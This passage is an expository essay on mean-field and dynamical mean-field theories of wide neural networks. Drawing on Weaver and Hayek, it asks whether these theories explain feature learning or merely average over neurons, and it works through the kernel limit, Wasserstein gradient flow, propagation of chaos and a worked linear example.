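# Mean-field and dynamical mean-field theories of neural networks: feature learning or mere averaging?

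## What is the charge of mere averaging?

A mean-field theory of a neural network describes a very wide network by a probability distribution over its neurons, rather than by listing them individually, and follows how training changes that distribution. Dynamical mean-field theory, a close relative that can handle many layers, replaces the interacting neurons with one typical neuron under random influences. The statistics of those influences must match what such neurons would produce. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, count both among the tools of statistical physics, which studies large-scale regularities in systems with very many interacting parts.

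This kind of theory is modeled on the physics of gases. Physicists derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many particles, but it accurately describes a real, finite volume of gas. They can use it without knowing where any one molecule is. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) hope for something similar in neural networks. They write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that in a limit of infinite width, "we can ignore what each individual neuron is doing".

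The charge is that the neurons of a trained network, unlike the particles of a gas, have taken on different jobs and work through particular connections, so a theory that averages over them discards what needs explaining. The argument is older than these networks. Warren Weaver, in *Science and Complexity* (1948), held that statistics works only where the parts of a system lack organization, and the economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964), held that it works by ignoring organization. The charge against mean-field theory applies their reasoning to artificial neural networks of this kind, which neither of them discussed.

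### Networks, features and circuits

A neural network turns an input, say the pixels of an image, into an output, say a label, by passing numbers through layers of simple units. These units are the neurons. Each one multiplies the numbers that reach it by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$ and passes the outcome on. That outcome is the neuron's activation. The layers between input and output are hidden layers, and the number of neurons in a hidden layer is its width, $N$. With one hidden layer and a single number as output, the whole network fits on one line:

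$$f(x)=c\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x)$$

Here $w_i$ is the vector of incoming weights of neuron $i$, $a_i$ is its outgoing weight, and $c$ is a constant multiplier that strongly affects the network's behavior.

Training begins from random weights, usually independent draws from a bell curve. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs on a set of training examples lie from the right answers. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight at once, how a small change would raise or lower the loss, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

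$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A trained network is what comes out after a great many such steps. As Simon and colleagues point out, nothing in this process is hidden: an experimenter can record every weight and every activation along the way. The trouble is that there are so many of them and that they all affect one another.

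Simon and colleagues repeat a small experiment, which Chizat and colleagues published in 2019, that shows what can happen to the neurons during training. A "teacher" network with three hidden neurons computes a function of two input numbers, and a "student" network with 200 hidden neurons is trained to match it. The function $\phi$ is the rectifier, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron has two incoming weights, which can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. The neuron responds to inputs on the arrow's side, more strongly the further they lie in its direction. The student's arrows start out pointing in all directions. With $c$ at 0.1/200, they grow and turn until they cluster around the teacher's three directions. With $c$ at 30/200, they hardly move, though the loss still falls.

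A feature is a property of the input that a neuron, or a group of neurons, has come to respond to. In the run with the small multiplier, the student acquires three features, one for each direction of the teacher. In feature learning, training changes the network's internal representation (the activations that an input produces in the hidden layers) in a way that depends on the task and affects the output. Researchers disagree about the exact definition, and Simon and colleagues report agreement only that the activations on a given input must change from their initial values. With the large multiplier, the activations barely change.

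A circuit is a set of neurons or features together with the connections through which they compute something identifiable. For example, two rectifier neurons can form a circuit if one has incoming weights $w$ and the other has $-w$. If both outgoing weights are 1, the pair computes the absolute value of $w\cdot x$. If the second outgoing weight is $-1$ instead, the pair computes $w\cdot x$ itself. Both neurons respond to the same inputs in each case, so the difference in function comes only from the outgoing weight.

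### Organized and disorganized complexity

Weaver's argument starts with the motion of a single billiard ball, which he called a problem of simplicity. It has only a few variables, and nineteenth-century mechanics could solve it completely. Ten or fifteen balls are already unmanageable in practice, because following each one takes too much work. With millions of balls, the problem becomes easier again if one asks different questions. Nobody can trace a particular ball, but statistical mechanics can give the average number of balls that strike a stretch of rail each second, or the average distance a ball travels between collisions. Weaver called this disorganized complexity. Such a system has very many variables that each behave erratically or in unknown ways, but the system as a whole has orderly averages. Life insurance companies depend on this, because they can predict the death rate among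 their customers rather well without knowing when any particular customer will die.

The statistical method requires not only a large number of parts but also that their positions and motions be, in Weaver's word, "helter-skelter". Weaver illustrated this by changing how the balls start. If they are lined up parallel to one side rail and all move in exactly parallel paths at right angles to the row, they never collide with one another and never touch two of the rails. The statistical method then no longer applies, even if the table holds as many balls as before.

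Weaver used "organized complexity" for problems whose parts are interrelated in a whole. These problems may have a moderate or large number of variables, but their defining feature is organization. One of his examples is a pair of chemical substances with the same atoms in mirror-image arrangements. One is poisonous and the other harmless, and counting atoms cannot distinguish them. Problems involving labour unions and the price of wheat also belong to this class. Weaver thought science needed something more than "the mathematics of averages" for such problems. He gave science fifty years to find it, and hoped the new electronic computers would help.

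A neural network at the start of training fits Weaver's description of disorganized complexity almost perfectly, since its weights are independent random draws. The fit is less obvious after training. In the student network with the small multiplier, 200 arrows that started out scattered have ended up in bundles. In a table that translates deep learning into the language of physics, Huang and Deng describe this change as a transition from a disordered phase to a structured one in which neurons specialize. They add that whether the transition is sharp depends on the model.

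While Weaver asked when statistics applies, Hayek asked in the fourth section of his essay what it leaves out. He argued that statistics deals with large numbers of elements by eliminating complexity, treating the elements as if they were not systematically connected. It replaces information about individual elements with the frequencies of their properties and ignores the elements' relative positions in a structure. This does no harm where the relations between elements are unimportant, and it may be the best one can do where they are unknown. But Hayek thought statistics was irrelevant where the relations are what needs explaining.

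Hayek allowed one exception. An investigator who has many complex structures of the same kind can count each whole structure as a unit, as a biologist does when tabulating which properties occur together in the members of a species. But the biologist needs an independent way to recognise members of the species, and the table will not show how an animal works inside. Hayek illustrated this with computers. If they were natural objects that people found in large numbers, no quantity of statistics on their inputs and outputs would enable an observer to predict what they do without the theory that determines their structure. *Hayek's The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, an introduction to a reprint of the essay, reads the example as a point about code. Someone who knows the machines' code has new hypotheses to test statistically, and can also describe the machines as algorithms rather than as the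 movements of electrons.

Someone who only correlates a network's inputs with its outputs is in the position of Hayek's observer. A mean-field theorist knows more, because the theory starts from the network's equations and its training rule. But the theorist may still not know the algorithm that training has encoded in the weights, and in this respect Hayek's example does count against the theory.

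Hayek also distinguished predicting a pattern from predicting an instance, and here he was friendlier to theories that leave things out. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on his method, explains that an algebraic equation defines a whole class of patterns, and that replacing its letters with numbers gives a particular instance. Hayek's example was the system of equations by which Léon Walras related all the prices and quantities in an economy. Nobody can fill in all the values needed to calculate the prices, so the theory has to remain "algebraic", and it predicts what kind of arrangement will appear without predicting the price of anything.

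A table of frequencies records actual numbers but omits the relations between the elements, while a theory of patterns describes the relations and leaves the numbers unspecified. It is not clear in advance which of these a mean-field theory resembles. Hayek left the numbers unspecified because he thought no one could collect the data of an economy. The weights of a network are stored in a file, so a theorist who leaves them out needs a different reason. Simon and colleagues give one, which is that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as large as the world and of little use.

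### The kernel limit

The clearest case for the charge is an infinite-width theory in which features disappear. The theory follows from setting the multiplier to $c=1/\sqrt N$. This is a natural choice because a sum of $N$ independent random terms with no preferred sign has a typical size of $\sqrt N$, so the multiplier keeps the output of a newly initialized network from exploding or vanishing as the width grows.

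Each neuron's contribution to the output is scaled by $1/\sqrt N$. The gradient for its weights carries the same factor, so training moves those weights by an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$. Together, the two factors make the change in the neuron's contribution of order $1/N$. But gradient descent pushes all $N$ neurons in directions that reduce the same error, so their changes add up to a change of order one in the output. As $N$ grows, the network still learns, but each neuron moves less and less. Chizat and colleagues called this kind of training "lazy". The student network is already lazy at a width of 200, where $1/\sqrt N$ is about 0.07, less than half the multiplier of 0.15 that left the arrows in place.

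To follow the output of such a network one needs only a kernel. In general a kernel is a table of similarities between inputs, which one computes by averaging products of activations over neurons. The version that governs training, the neural tangent kernel, adds a second product to the average. For the network on one line it is

$$K(x,x')=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\phi(w_i\cdot x)\,\phi(w_i\cdot x')+a_i^2\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x)\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x')\;x\cdot x'\Big]$$

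where $\phi'$ is the slope of $\phi$. The first product compares a neuron's activations on the two inputs, and the second compares how sensitive those activations are to the neuron's incoming weights. When the loss is half the sum of the squared errors and the steps are very small, the output on any input $x$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\sum_{\mu}K(x,x_\mu)\,\big[f(x_\mu)-y_\mu\big]$$

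The prediction for $x$ thus changes in response to the errors on the training examples $x_\mu$, whose correct answers are $y_\mu$, with each error weighted by the similarity between $x_\mu$ and $x$.

Since $K$ is an average over many independent random neurons, the law of large numbers makes it practically the same for every random start. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) derives this and, more surprisingly, shows that $K$ also stops changing during training. The original proof, in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), covers networks with several hidden layers, whose widths go to infinity one after another, and holds for any stretch of training over which the total training signal stays bounded. In this kernel limit, training reduces to regression with a measure of similarity that the architecture fixes in advance. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*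 (2026) describes the network's internal representations in this limit as essentially frozen, and *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) likens such a network to a fixed feature extractor.

A plot of word vectors shows the loss. Word2Vec gives each word a vector, or list of numbers, and is useful because words of a similar kind get similar vectors. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) plotted the vectors for US states and large US cities. In the kernel limit, the points lie essentially at random, but in networks scaled differently so that features can form, the cities and states separate, and more clearly as the width increases.

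Bayesian neural networks lead to the same conclusion. They give the weights a prior distribution instead of searching for a single best set (Neal, 2012, *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining*). At infinite width the result is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that is determined by its mean and a kernel. *Why bigger is not always better* (Aitchison, 2019) concludes that such a network cannot learn representations, because the hyperparameters (settings the designer chooses beforehand) determine its kernel and the data have no influence on it. *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* (Pleiss and Cunningham, 2021) notes that Neal, who first proved the Gaussian-process limit, called it "disappointing" because infinite networks have no hidden units that represent hidden features.

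Pleiss and Cunningham also tested the effect of width when it adds no capacity. They used models whose layers can represent practically any function at any width, and fitted them to noisy data with a sudden step. The model reproduced the step at width one, but the fit got worse as the model widened. The infinitely wide model could not follow the step at all, because its kernel treats every part of the input line alike. Ordinary networks trained with a penalty on large weights showed a similar pattern on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs. Sufficiently deep networks performed best at about 500 neurons per layer and got worse beyond that. This decline need not appear in networks trained without such a penalty, so the results don't show that width is harmful in general.

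Some researchers dispute that the kernel limit lacks features. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) accepts that each neuron's activation converges to its initial value, but argues that the vanishing changes add up across neurons, and it uses this to define features that do evolve during training. The argument has some force, because a tiny shift shared by all the neurons can be large in total. But it does not restore specialization, since no single neuron in such a network comes to respond to anything new. The kernel theory still has uses. According to Simon and colleagues, it reproduces scaling laws (the regular fall of error with more data or larger models), and there is evidence that the fine-tuning of language models stays close to this regime. However, its estimates of how many examples a network needs are often too high.

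In Weaver's terms, the kernel limit is disorganized complexity. The neurons start disordered and stay that way, so averages over them are exactly the right description. The theory overlooks no organization, because none forms. Its defect is that it describes a network that does not learn features. This results from the scaling, since infinite width alone does not stop the neurons from moving. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* proves, for a broad family of scalings, that an infinitely wide network either can learn features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. Replacing $c=1/\sqrt N$ with $c=1/N$ gives the mean-field limit, in which neurons keep moving during training. Whether the charge of mere averaging applies to that limit is still open.

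### Three claims to test

The charge combines three claims, and a theory could be guilty of one and innocent of the others.

Hayek's part of the charge is that the theory treats neurons as unconnected. Neurons in a network depend on one another in at least two ways. First, they share an error, $f(x_\mu)-y_\mu$, which they produce together and which drives each of them. Second, they have positions, because a neuron in one layer feeds particular neurons in the next. With a single hidden layer, position matters little, because the output is a sum that stays the same if two neurons trade places along with all their weights. With several layers, it matters which neurons a neuron is connected to, so Hayek's objection is stronger. How far the objection applies to a given theory depends on which of these dependences remain in its equations.

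Weaver's phrase about averages suggests a different claim, that the theory keeps averages and nothing else. To judge this claim, we need to distinguish an average from a distribution. The circuit for the absolute value has incoming weights $w$ and $-w$, which average to zero, as do those of two dead neurons with no incoming weights. A distribution that records how many neurons have which weights still includes both $w$ and $-w$. It also captures the wiring if it is a distribution over whole neurons, with each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights kept together. Separate distributions of incoming and outgoing weights could not distinguish a pair that computes $w\cdot x$ from a pair that computes $-w\cdot x$. The same distinction applies to Weaver's parallel balls. Their average speed is unremarkable, but the full distribution of positions and velocities shows that all the velocities are equal,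 so no two balls will collide. Counting whole neurons in this way is close to Hayek's exception, in which the units are structures. We therefore have to ask whether each theory follows the entire distribution or only a few averages over it.

The remaining claim is that particular circuits and rare features get lost, which could be true even of a theory that follows the entire distribution. A rare feature may be thinly represented, meaning that only a small fraction of the neurons carry it, or seldom active, meaning that it matters on only a small fraction of the inputs, though many neurons may carry it. A theory might keep one kind and lose the other. The risk is easiest to see for a single neuron, whose share of a distribution over $N$ neurons is $1/N$ and vanishes as $N$ goes to infinity. Testing this claim requires a limit in which the neurons move, because no neuron ever specializes in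 the kernel limit.

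## How does training become the motion of a distribution of neurons?

The derivation starts from the network with one hidden layer and sets its multiplier to $1/N$, so that the output is an average over the neurons:

$$f(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x)$$

Take half the sum of the squared errors as the loss, and write $e_\mu=f(x_\mu)-y_\mu$ for the error on training example $\mu$. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights of any one neuron carries a factor $1/N$, because that neuron supplies only one $N$th of the output. Theorists therefore multiply the learning rate by $N$, which keeps the neurons moving at a speed that does not depend on the width. With very small steps, gradient descent becomes

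$$\frac{da_i}{dt}=-\sum_\mu e_\mu\,\phi(w_i\cdot x_\mu),\qquad \frac{dw_i}{dt}=-\sum_\mu e_\mu\,a_i\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x_\mu)\,x_\mu$$

Apart from the errors $e_\mu$, everything on the right-hand sides belongs to neuron $i$ or to the training data. The other neurons affect neuron $i$ only through these errors, which depend on the combined output of all the neurons. A neuron with given weights therefore moves the same way in any two networks that have the same outputs on the training examples.

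The neurons still interact. Writing out $f$ inside $e_\mu$ splits a neuron's velocity into a pull toward the right answers, which would act on it even if it were alone, and $N$ small pushes, one for each neuron in the network. Two neurons that respond to the same inputs, with outgoing weights of the same sign, push each other's contributions down, because each removes some of the error that the other would have corrected. Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, identify the two parts with what physicists call potential energy and interaction energy. Each push is of order $1/N$ and depends on the weights of the two neurons, but not on which two neurons they are. The network's output is already an average over its neurons, so theorists aren't adding the averaging afterwards.

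### Two scalings compared

In the kernel limit, tiny shifts in many neurons add up to a sizeable change in the output. In a network of 10,000 neurons, a helpful shift of about 0.01 in each changes the output by one unit. With the multiplier $1/N$, the same change requires every neuron to move by about one unit, the size of its initial weights.

Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2024) write in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* that the standard settings of deep learning software correspond to a scaling of $1/\sqrt N$, and that a two-layer network has to use $1/N$ to leave the kernel regime as its width grows. They add that state-of-the-art implementations now use generalizations of this mean-field scaling. With the $1/N$ scaling, the random contributions of the neurons largely cancel at the start of training, leaving a remainder with a typical size of $1/\sqrt N$, so a very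 wide network begins by computing almost exactly zero.

### From a list to a distribution

The output stays the same if neurons trade places, so their numbering carries no information. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning*, takes this as the reason to replace the list of neurons by a probability distribution $\rho$ over their weights. This is the neuron distribution. The output becomes

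$$f(x)=\int a\,\phi(w\cdot x)\,d\rho(a,w)$$

For a network of finite width, $\rho$ consists of $N$ spikes, each with mass $1/N$, and the integral equals the earlier sum. For an infinitely wide network, $\rho$ can be a smooth density. In both cases $\rho$ is a distribution over pairs $(a,w)$, so each neuron's outgoing weight stays paired with its incoming weights.

Every neuron obeys the same equation of motion, so one can read the equation as a field of velocities $V(a,w)$ that covers the whole space of possible weights. A neuron moves with the velocity it finds at its current position. The neuron distribution then changes according to the continuity equation, which physicists also use for fluids:

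$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t}+\nabla\cdot(\rho V)=0$$

The fraction of neurons inside any small box in weight space can change only when neurons cross its walls, because neurons move continuously and none are created or destroyed. Chewi and colleagues describe other training schemes in which a particle (here, a neuron) can also gain or lose mass, and so become more or less important without moving. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't allow this, so more neurons can come to carry a feature only by moving to it.

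The equation is hard because $V$ depends on $\rho$. The distribution determines the output, which determines the errors, which determine the velocities, which change the distribution. A solution has to satisfy all these relations at once.

Replacing the list of neurons with a distribution is exact at any width and loses only the neurons' numbering. Chewi and colleagues state that if $\rho$ starts as $N$ spikes, it remains $N$ spikes, and these follow the same path as $N$ neurons trained by gradient descent with very small steps. They say the reformulation is useful because the equation also makes sense for smooth starting distributions, where mathematicians can prove things that they can't prove for a list. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (E, Ma and colleagues, 2020) discusses a proposal that goes further by starting from a continuous model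 and treating actual networks as discrete approximations to it, much as a numerical analyst approximates a fluid on a grid.

Four groups arrived at the mean-field limit independently in the spring of 2018. Chewi and colleagues give the papers' release dates as 18 April (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen), 2 May (Sirignano and Spiliopoulos; Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden) and 24 May (Chizat and Bach).

### Steepest descent for a distribution

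Gradient descent moves a network's weights in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. The distribution $\rho$ also moves in the direction in which the loss falls fastest, if we measure distances between distributions in the right way.

The right way to measure the distance between two distributions is the Wasserstein distance, which goes back to Gaspard Monge's 1781 question about how to move a pile of sand into a ditch with the least work. Any plan for carrying one distribution into the other has a total, found by multiplying each bit of mass by the square of the distance it moves and adding up the results. The smallest total over all plans is the squared Wasserstein distance $W_2^2$. If every neuron shifts by 0.01, the distribution moves by 0.01. Under a point-by-point comparison, the two sets of spikes would not overlap, so this tiny shift would count as a complete change.

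With this distance, Peyré builds up the motion from small steps of length $\tau$. At each step, the next distribution is the one that minimizes

$$L(\rho)+\frac{1}{2\tau}W_2^2(\rho_t,\rho)$$

so it lowers the loss $L$ as far as it can while paying for the distance its neurons travel. As $\tau$ shrinks to zero, the steps merge into a continuous motion, the Wasserstein gradient flow. Its velocities are the downhill slopes of a landscape over the space of weights:

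$$\Psi(a,w)=\sum_\mu e_\mu\,a\,\phi(w\cdot x_\mu),\qquad V=-\nabla\Psi$$

Differentiating $\Psi$ with respect to $a$ and $w$ gives the two equations of motion for a single neuron. $\Psi(a,w)$ is the rate at which the loss would rise if one added a small quantity of neurons with those weights. All the neurons move downhill on the same $\Psi$, which changes as the errors change.

The history of a distribution does not by itself show which neuron went where. Peyré gives the example of a round Gaussian cloud, which looks the same at every moment while its particles rotate about the center. Infinitely many velocity fields are compatible with any given history, but only one of them, apart from technicalities about empty regions, is the gradient of a function. That field also moves the particles with the least kinetic energy. The training rule produces a field of this kind, which rules out hidden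 rotation, so the theory specifies the path of a neuron from any starting point.

### Why the neurons become independent

The initial weights of different neurons are independent random draws. Training could destroy that independence, because after one step neurons 1 and 2 have both responded to an error that depends on both of them. Each influences the other only at order $1/N$, but there are $N$ neurons and many steps, so small dependences could accumulate.

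Mathematicians have shown that they don't, at least over a limited time. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (Chizat, Marion and Yesbay, 2025) gives a recent proof that covers plain gradient descent as a special case. The proof assigns each neuron an imaginary twin, which has the same initial weights but moves according to the errors of the infinitely wide network rather than those of the actual one. The infinite network's errors aren't random, so the twins never influence one another. Since their starting points are independent, their entire paths are too.

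It remains to show that each neuron stays close to its twin. They can separate for two reasons. First, $N$ random neurons only approximate the output of the infinite network. The expected squared error of an average of $N$ independent draws is the variance divided by $N$, so this discrepancy vanishes as the width grows. E and colleagues point out that this rate does not depend on the number of dimensions. Second, neurons that have strayed from their twins distort the errors, which pushes all the neurons further off course. The proof bounds this magnification by a factor of $e^{2CT}$, where $T$ is the training time and $C$ measures how sharply the velocities can vary. The factor may be enormous, but it does not depend on $N$, so for a fixed training time the magnified discrepancy still shrinks to zero as the width grows.

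As the width goes to infinity, the paths of any fixed number of neurons, say ten, converge to independent copies of the same random path, whose only randomness is its starting point. This result is called propagation of chaos, where "chaos" is the traditional word for this kind of independence. Theorists assume independence only at the start of training and derive from the training equations that it persists in the infinite-width limit. For a finite network, treating the neurons as independent is an approximation that has to be justified.

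Chizat and colleagues prove the result for neurons whose responses are bounded and smooth. In an ordinary two-layer network, this condition requires bounded weights, though they expect that more technical work could relax it. The restriction to a finite training time $T$ is more serious, because their bound grows exponentially with $T$.

Independence also allows neurons to cluster. In the student network that learned from a teacher with three neurons, the neurons ended up in bundles around three directions, as independent draws from a distribution with three bundles would. Independence excludes only coordination between particular neurons beyond what the distribution already describes. For example, two rectifier neurons with incoming weights $w$ and $-w$ can together compute an absolute value. In the mean-field limit, a group of neurons near $w$ and another near $-w$ compute it together,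 but no neuron in one group is paired with a particular neuron in the other, and deleting any single neuron makes no difference to the output.

Hayek complained that statistics treats elements as if they were not systematically connected. This is only partly true of the mean-field limit for a single hidden layer. The neurons remain connected in the equations through their shared error, which drives all of their motion, but the connection between any two neurons vanishes as $N$ grows because its strength is of order $1/N$.

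Dropout, a common training technique that switches off a random selection of neurons at every step, is another example of how much can happen to single neurons without being visible in the output. Chizat and colleagues found that, with fixed dropout and learning rates, each neuron of the infinitely wide network either moves or stands still at each step, depending on its own random draw. Two neurons with identical initial weights therefore soon separate, but the network's output still evolves deterministically.

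### A worked example

With linear neurons and a single input number, one can solve the whole problem by hand. Let $\phi(z)=z$, so that the network computes

$$f(x)=m\,x,\qquad m=\text{mean}(a\,w)$$

Let the right answer for input $x$ be $x$ itself, and let the inputs have an average square of 1. The loss is then $\tfrac12(m-1)^2$, and the network has learned the task when $m=1$. At the start, $a$ and $w$ are independent standard Gaussians, so $m=0$. The equations of motion reduce to

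$$\frac{da}{dt}=(1-m)\,w,\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=(1-m)\,a$$

Each weight of a neuron grows in proportion to the other, and the shared factor $1-m$ is all that the neuron receives from the rest of the network. The coordinates $u=(a+w)/\sqrt2$ and $v=(a-w)/\sqrt2$ separate the two equations:

$$\frac{du}{dt}=(1-m)\,u,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=-(1-m)\,v$$

Let $s$ be the total of $1-m$ accumulated over time. Then every neuron's $u$ has grown by the factor $e^{s}$ and its $v$ has shrunk by the factor $e^{-s}$. Both coordinates began with a variance of 1, and $aw=(u^2-v^2)/2$, so

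$$m=\frac{e^{2s}-e^{-2s}}{2}$$

Training stops when $m=1$, at $e^{2s}=1+\sqrt2$. Training therefore multiplies the variance of $u$ by 2.414 and that of $v$ by 0.414, stretching the round cloud of neurons into an ellipse along the line $a=w$.

The fate of each neuron follows from where it started. Its $u$ ends up 1.55 times as large and its $v$ 0.64 times as large. For three starting points this gives:

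| Start $(a, w)$ | End $(a, w)$ | $aw$ at the start | $aw$ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.55, 1.55) | 1 | 2.41 |
| (1, 0) | (1.10, 0.46) | 0 | 0.50 |
| (1, −1) | (0.64, −0.64) | −1 | −0.41 |

The neuron in the last row worked against the task at the beginning and still does at the end, though less strongly. The share of neurons whose two weights have the same sign rises from one half to three quarters, so a quarter of the neurons in the fully trained network push the output in the wrong direction. The network still computes $x$ without error because the task constrains only the average over neurons.

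The means of $a$ and $w$ stay at zero throughout training. Their variances both rise from 1 to 1.414, and their correlation rises from 0 to 0.707. If the target had been $-x$, the coordinates $u$ and $v$ would have exchanged roles, and the correlation would have ended at $-0.707$. The separate distributions of $a$ and $w$ would have been the same, so only their joint distribution shows which of the two functions the network computes.

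If the same network has the multiplier $1/\sqrt N$, it needs an average $aw$ of only $1/\sqrt N$ to compute $x$. With 10,000 neurons, that is a correlation of about 0.01. The random start already produces correlations of that size, so the trained population is hardly distinguishable from an untrained one. The kernel in this example is the sum of the averages of $a^2$ and $w^2$, times the product of the two inputs. That sum stays at 2 in the kernel limit but rises to 2.83 in the mean-field limit.

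Peyré treats the general case, in which linear neurons have many inputs and outputs. If the neuron distribution starts as a Gaussian centered on zero, it stays one. Its variances and covariances then determine it completely, so a single equation for these few averages describes all of training. When training converges to a finite minimum, the network computes the best linear fit to the data.

This convenience depends on the neurons being linear. A linear neuron's velocity is proportional to its weights, so the motion can stretch or rotate a Gaussian cloud but leaves it Gaussian. A rectifier neuron's velocity depends on its weights in a more complicated way, and the cloud may not stay Gaussian. The student network's neurons, for example, form three bundles, and a Gaussian can't have three separate peaks, which means one must follow the entire distribution.

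### When training finds the best fit

The example reached zero error, but that doesn't guarantee that training succeeds in general. A network of finite width can get stuck at weights where no small step lowers the loss, even though much better weights exist elsewhere. Chizat and Bach proved that, under certain conditions, this cannot happen in the mean-field limit. In Peyré's restatement for two-layer rectifier networks with squared error, if the initial neuron distribution has a density over the space of all weights and the flow converges, then its limit has the lowest loss that any neuron distribution can achieve.

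The result depends mainly on the condition on the initial distribution. The initial density must cover every direction of weight space, as a Gaussian does. A density confined to a small patch is not enough. Suppose that all the training inputs are positive numbers and that every neuron starts with an incoming weight close to $-1$. The rectifiers then have zero output and zero slope on every example, so no neuron ever moves and the network learns nothing.

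The linear example can fail in a similar way. If all its neurons start on the line $a=-w$, then $u$ is zero for each of them and stays zero, because $u$ grows at a rate proportional to its current value. Their $v$ shrinks toward zero, and so does the output, which should approach $x$. With even a slight spread off the line, such as a variance of one millionth in $u$, training eventually reaches zero error, but $u$ first has to grow by a factor of about 1,400 instead of 1.55. Covering every direction guarantees that at least a few neurons are available, which is the minimum that a feature represented by few neurons would need.

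Coverage suffices because of the shape of the loss. The output is linear in $\rho$, so the squared error is convex along mixtures, meaning that the loss of a mixture of two distributions is never higher than the same weighted average of their losses. If training had settled on a suboptimal distribution, mixing in neurons of some other kind would therefore lower the loss. But gradient descent can't mix them in. It can only move existing neurons through weight space, and Chewi and colleagues note that the loss is not generally convex along such paths.

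Rectifier neurons make it possible to avoid this problem. Doubling all the weights of such a neuron quadruples its contribution, so if neurons in some direction would help, the landscape $\Psi$ slopes downward without end in that direction. Any neurons already near it would keep growing, which contradicts the assumption that training had settled. The condition is needed because this argument requires some neurons to be there. Neurons can turn toward a direction that was empty at the start, but nothing guarantees that they will, and in the two failures above none of them did. If the cloud covers every direction at the start, it still does at any later time, because training deforms it continuously and can't open a gap in it.

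Some researchers instead get coverage by adding noise to training, and Chewi and colleagues cite several such proposals. The noise adds a diffusion term to the continuity equation, like the one that describes how heat spreads, so the neuron distribution spreads out even if it began as a set of spikes.

Chizat and Bach's theorem applies to limits of the flow but does not prove that the flow reaches one. Peyré calls such results non-quantitative because nobody knows how many neurons a network needs for the guarantee to apply. Chizat and Bach did show that a finite network follows the infinite one over controlled stretches of time, though how closely is a separate question. Even a perfect fit to the training examples may not generalize, since distributions with equally low training loss can differ in how well they fit new examples. The proof also covers only networks with a single hidden layer,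 and according to Peyré, extending these guarantees to deeper networks is still largely an open problem.

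## What does dynamical mean-field theory track in a deep network?

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron is described by its incoming weights, one for each input number, and an outgoing weight. The number of weights per neuron doesn't depend on the network's width, so a distribution over these weights can replace the individual neurons. In a second hidden layer, each neuron has an incoming weight for every one of the $N$ neurons in the layer below, so the distribution has to cover a space whose dimension grows with the width.

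The weights between two hidden layers form a large matrix, with a million entries if each layer has 1,000 neurons. They start as independent random numbers, but training changes each one in a way that depends on the data and on the other weights. Activations pass forward through this matrix, and the signals that gradient descent uses to compute weight changes pass backward through the same weights, so any chance pattern in the matrix affects both.

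Theorists also can't copy the multiplier $1/N$ from the single-layer theory into every layer. At the start of training, the random terms in each neuron's sum largely cancel, so dividing by $N$ shrinks the signal by a factor of $\sqrt N$ at each layer. With 10,000 neurons per layer, three such layers would reduce it to a millionth of its original size. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) notes that standard mean-field scalings make signals or gradients vanish in deep architectures.

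Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, avoid both problems. They use a multiplier of $1/\sqrt N$ between hidden layers and one of order $1/N$ only at the output, and they track the activations instead of the weights. Their method, dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), comes from the physics of spin glasses, which are magnets with random interactions between their atoms.

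### From weights to kernels

Take a network with $L$ hidden layers. Let $h^\ell_\mu$ be the list of preactivations in layer $\ell$ on training example $\mu$, that is, the weighted sums to which the neurons apply $\phi$. Then

$$h^{\ell+1}_\mu=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\,W^\ell\phi(h^\ell_\mu),\qquad f_\mu=\frac{1}{\gamma_0N}\,a\cdot\phi(h^L_\mu)$$

where $W^\ell$ is the matrix between layers $\ell$ and $\ell+1$, and $a$ contains the outgoing weights of the last hidden layer. All the weights start as standard Gaussians. The number $\gamma_0$ does not depend on the width, and it will turn out to set the strength of feature learning.

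Gradient descent needs to know how sensitive the output is to each neuron's preactivation. Call this sensitivity, scaled so that its size doesn't depend on $N$, the neuron's backward signal $g$. A weight then changes in proportion to three things: the error, the activation of the neuron below it and the backward signal of the neuron above it. Adding up all the changes until time $t$ gives

$$W^\ell(t)=W^\ell(0)-\frac{\gamma_0}{\sqrt N}\int_0^t\sum_\alpha e_\alpha(s)\,g^{\ell+1}_\alpha(s)\,\phi(h^\ell_\alpha(s))^{\top}ds$$

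Each single weight moves by only about $1/\sqrt N$, but the changes line up with the activations, so together they can shift a preactivation by an amount of order one. Substituting this matrix into the formula for the preactivations shows how:

$$h^{\ell+1}_\mu(t)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}W^\ell(0)\,\phi(h^\ell_\mu(t))-\gamma_0\int_0^t\sum_\alpha e_\alpha(s)\,\Phi^\ell_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)\,g^{\ell+1}_\alpha(s)\,ds$$

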